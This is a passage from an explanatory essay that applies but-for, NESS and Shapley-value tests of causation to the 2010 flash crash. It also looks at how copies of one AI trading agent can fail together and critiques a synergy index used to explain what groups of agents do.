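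In a further study, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer "suggestive evidence" for a different explanation. Some traders normally link markets by buying in one and selling in another, which keeps prices in line. When they stopped, the fund had to rely on buyers in a single market. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the first shares to lose this link were also the first to crash. But Aldrich and colleagues cite an estimate that the link between the E-mini and a matching share fund broke at about 2:44:27, more than three minutes after the steep fall began. The broken link therefore better explains how far the E-mini fell than why it started falling.

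### Applying the tests

Whether the crash can be attributed to the fund, the high-frequency traders or Sarao depends on whether it would have happened without that party, given the state of the market that day.

| What the crash needed | But-for causes | NESS causes | Shapley shares (fund, high-frequency traders, Sarao) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's program | Fund | Fund | 1, 0, 0 |
| The program and the high-frequency traders | Both | Both | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
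| The program and either of the others | Fund | All three | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| All three | All three | All three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The staff report attributes the early fall to combined selling by the program, high-frequency traders and others. This fits the second row best. Aldrich and colleagues think the program and the unsettled market were enough. That fits the first row if the high-frequency traders count as part of the market, and the second if they count as agents. The case against Sarao holds only if one of the last two rows applies.

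Each method requires different facts. The but-for test requires knowing what would have happened without one suspect. NESS requires a causal law that specifies which conditions guarantee a crash. The Shapley value requires the outcome for all eight combinations of the three suspects, only one of which occurred that afternoon.

Other days give some clues. High-frequency traders were active every day. Aldrich and colleagues found similar imbalances between buy and sell orders, consistent with Sarao's strategy, on several days in late April and early May when the market did not crash. In the previous year, investors had also completed two sales at least as large as the fund's. However, market conditions differed on those days, and the same company had carried out one of those sales much more slowly, so we can't use these days to fill in the missing combinations with any confidence.

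As with the payment agents, the shares depend on how we group the traders. Suppose purchases are fixed at 50,000 contracts and we divide responsibility for the excess selling of 30,000. If the other sellers count as one agent, neither they nor the fund could have caused any excess alone, so each gets half. If they count as nine agents who sold 5,000 contracts each, the fund's share drops to 35 per cent. In reality, about 250 firms traded E-minis between 2 and 3 pm, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. An exact calculation for 250 agents would require a value for each of about 10⁷⁵ coalitions.

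### Unknown rules and changing responses

A structural-equation model of the crash would need an equation for how each firm reacted. The staff report gives the 9 per cent rule for the fund's program. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts have no access to the other firms' algorithms, cannot reproduce human traders' strategies and cannot rerun the day's trading.

Neither study had complete records, either. Kirilenko and colleagues could see which account made each trade but not the unfilled orders, which Sarao's strategy depended on. Aldrich and colleagues could see unfilled orders, but the exchange does not tell the public who placed them.

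Sometimes even the direction of causation is unclear. Around the time the crash began, published reports of trades in a large share fund started to lag. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted old prices, or the rush of trading may have delayed the reports. Aldrich and colleagues leave both possibilities open, while the regulators' staff did not think delays were the main cause.

Removing one trader would also have changed what the others did, but the calculation that removed the fund's 35,000 sales kept all other trades the same. Investors bought about ten times as much as in the same 13 minutes on the previous three days, and many presumably did so because the price was falling. Without the program, they would have bought less and frightened investors would have sold less. Nobody knows which change would have been larger because, as with the patient who might have taken a different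 drug, the records alone do not determine the answer.

Aldrich and colleagues simulated a market with two high-frequency traders and one agent representing everyone else. In their model, the chance of a crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders to other investors. They accept that other explanations could fit the data, and each could give a different answer about what would have happened without the fund. Such a simulation is better evidence that a mechanism is possible than that it operated on 6 May.

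Developers of AI agents could collect some of the missing information in advance. Hammond and colleagues note that developers test systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and recommend testing them together and checking how well the results match real use. Such tests could show how one firm's agent responds when another's behaves differently, as long as the firms don't change their agents afterwards.

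### What would normal trading have been?

To say how much harm the fund did, we also need a baseline for its conduct. It could have sold nothing, sold the same amount over five hours, or refused to sell below a certain price. If the baseline is no sale, we attribute to the fund the effects of a lawful decision to reduce its risk. If the baseline is a slower sale, we attribute to the fund only the effects of how it chose to sell.

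People disagree about how unusual the sale was. The staff report calls it the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position that year up to 6 May. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes the order as "large but basically unremarkable" for a company that had made similar trades for decades. Both descriptions can be true. By the volumes Kirilenko and colleagues report, the 75,000 contracts were less than 2 per cent of the day's trading, but the program sold them into a market that was short of buyers.

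The high-frequency traders had no clear duty either. Kirilenko and colleagues note that nobody has to keep trading in the E-mini market, so a firm that stopped broke no rule. Of the three suspects, only Sarao clearly broke one. The experiments with Billy and Suzy showed that people tend to see rule-breakers as more of a cause, so they would tend to single out Sarao, even though the evidence of any effect is weakest for him.

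### Failing for the same reason

No single party stood out as the likely cause of the crash in individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp fall in prices, so that staff could check for bad data and excessive risk. When prices dropped, many of these systems paused together, and a significant number of firms then left the market completely.

Each firm's pause was sensible. The staff report concludes that one firm's withdrawal may have little effect, but many at once can cause a crisis. As in the 5–0 vote, probably no single withdrawal passes the but-for test, though each may be a NESS cause.

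Hammond and colleagues list failures caused by similarity among agents as one of the risks of AI networks. They point out that developers can copy one AI system millions of times. Suppose ten firms each use a trading agent that has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing from the market on a bad day, and a crash occurs if at least eight withdraw. If the agents withdraw independently, the chance of a crash is about one in 2.7 million. If all ten run the same model and always withdraw together, the chance is one in ten. Testing any single agent would show the same 10 per cent chance of withdrawal in both cases.

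If a flaw in the shared model makes all ten firms withdraw, the flaw is a but-for cause of the crash. No single firm's decision to use the model is a but-for cause, because the other nine withdrawals would have been enough. But if we calculate Shapley values for the developer and the ten firms, the developer's share is only 3/11, or 27 per cent, and each firm's is about 7 per cent. Together, the firms get most of the total only because there are ten of them. As with the payment agents, the but-for result is the better guide to what to fix.

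### Measuring effects that no agent has alone

When traders cause a crash only in combination, an investigator may want to know how much of the effect is joint. Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, offers a measure of this as part of a method for explaining what groups of learning agents do:

1. Fit a structural-equation model to records of the agents' interactions.
2. Replace one agent's actions with baseline behaviour, and use the model to estimate how the other agents and the environment would respond.
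3. Subtract the estimated outcome from the actual one to get that agent's contribution, or calculate Shapley values if the agents interact strongly.
4. Compare what the group achieves with what its members achieve separately.

The last step uses a *synergy index*. Let Y be the outcome when all the agents act, and T the sum of the outcomes when each agent acts alone while the others follow the baseline.

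synergy index = (Y − T) / max(Y, T)

If the other sellers in the flash crash count as one agent, they and the fund together produced an excess of 30,000 contracts, and neither would have produced any excess alone, so the index is 1. For two fires that could each have burned down the same house, the index is −0.5, because the separate losses add up to twice the actual loss. The payment vote has an index of 1 whether it was 5–0 or 3–2, since no single approval could release the money. The index therefore shows whether a harm needed several agents, but not whether any one of them could have prevented it.

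The formula gives misleading results when outcomes are negative, as losses often are. If two agents lose $30 each when acting alone and $90 together, the index is (−90 + 60) / −60, or +0.5, although Weinberg interprets a positive index as a benefit of working together. In one test, three agents had to spread out without colliding. Their average score was −73.4 and the index was 0.461, which Weinberg reads as the group doing 46 per cent better than the sum of its members, although the formula implies that it did worse. Recording a harm as a positive amount avoids this problem, because a positive index then means extra harm.

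Weinberg tested the method on four simulated tasks with two or three agents each, in a total of 90 runs. The method took an average of 0.79 seconds per task, and the agents' scores varied by less than 0.05 when he repeated the analysis. In a navigation task, the more skilled agent got the higher score (5.33 versus 4.87). These results show that the method is fast and stable, but give little evidence that it divides credit correctly. The reported results also conflict, because all three traffic-light agents have negative contributions in the table of scores, but Weinberg calls them positive in the discussion.

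Applying the method to the flash crash would be much harder. Weinberg's sampling works for up to about four agents, whereas more than 15,000 accounts traded E-minis that week. It also assumes that the agents' strategies stay the same. The tests used random action as the baseline, which is a strange standard for a fund that wants to reduce its risk. The method also learns its equations from records, and those of ordinary trading may reveal little about how firms behave in a collapse.

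### Changing the market's rules

The regulators acted without first dividing responsibility among the traders. On 10 June 2010, the SEC approved a rule that pauses trading in an S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moves by 10 per cent within five minutes. The SEC thus treated the lack of a coordinated pause as a cause of the crash, much as the missing check was a cause when a team of AI agents paid a forged invoice.

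The E-mini's recovery after its five-second pause supports that choice, but not conclusively. Aldrich and colleagues found that the usual links between markets did not return until about 2:55 pm. They also note that late trade reports began to carry a warning label shortly after the pause. The label may have reassured traders, so it is uncertain even whether the pause or the label ended the crash.
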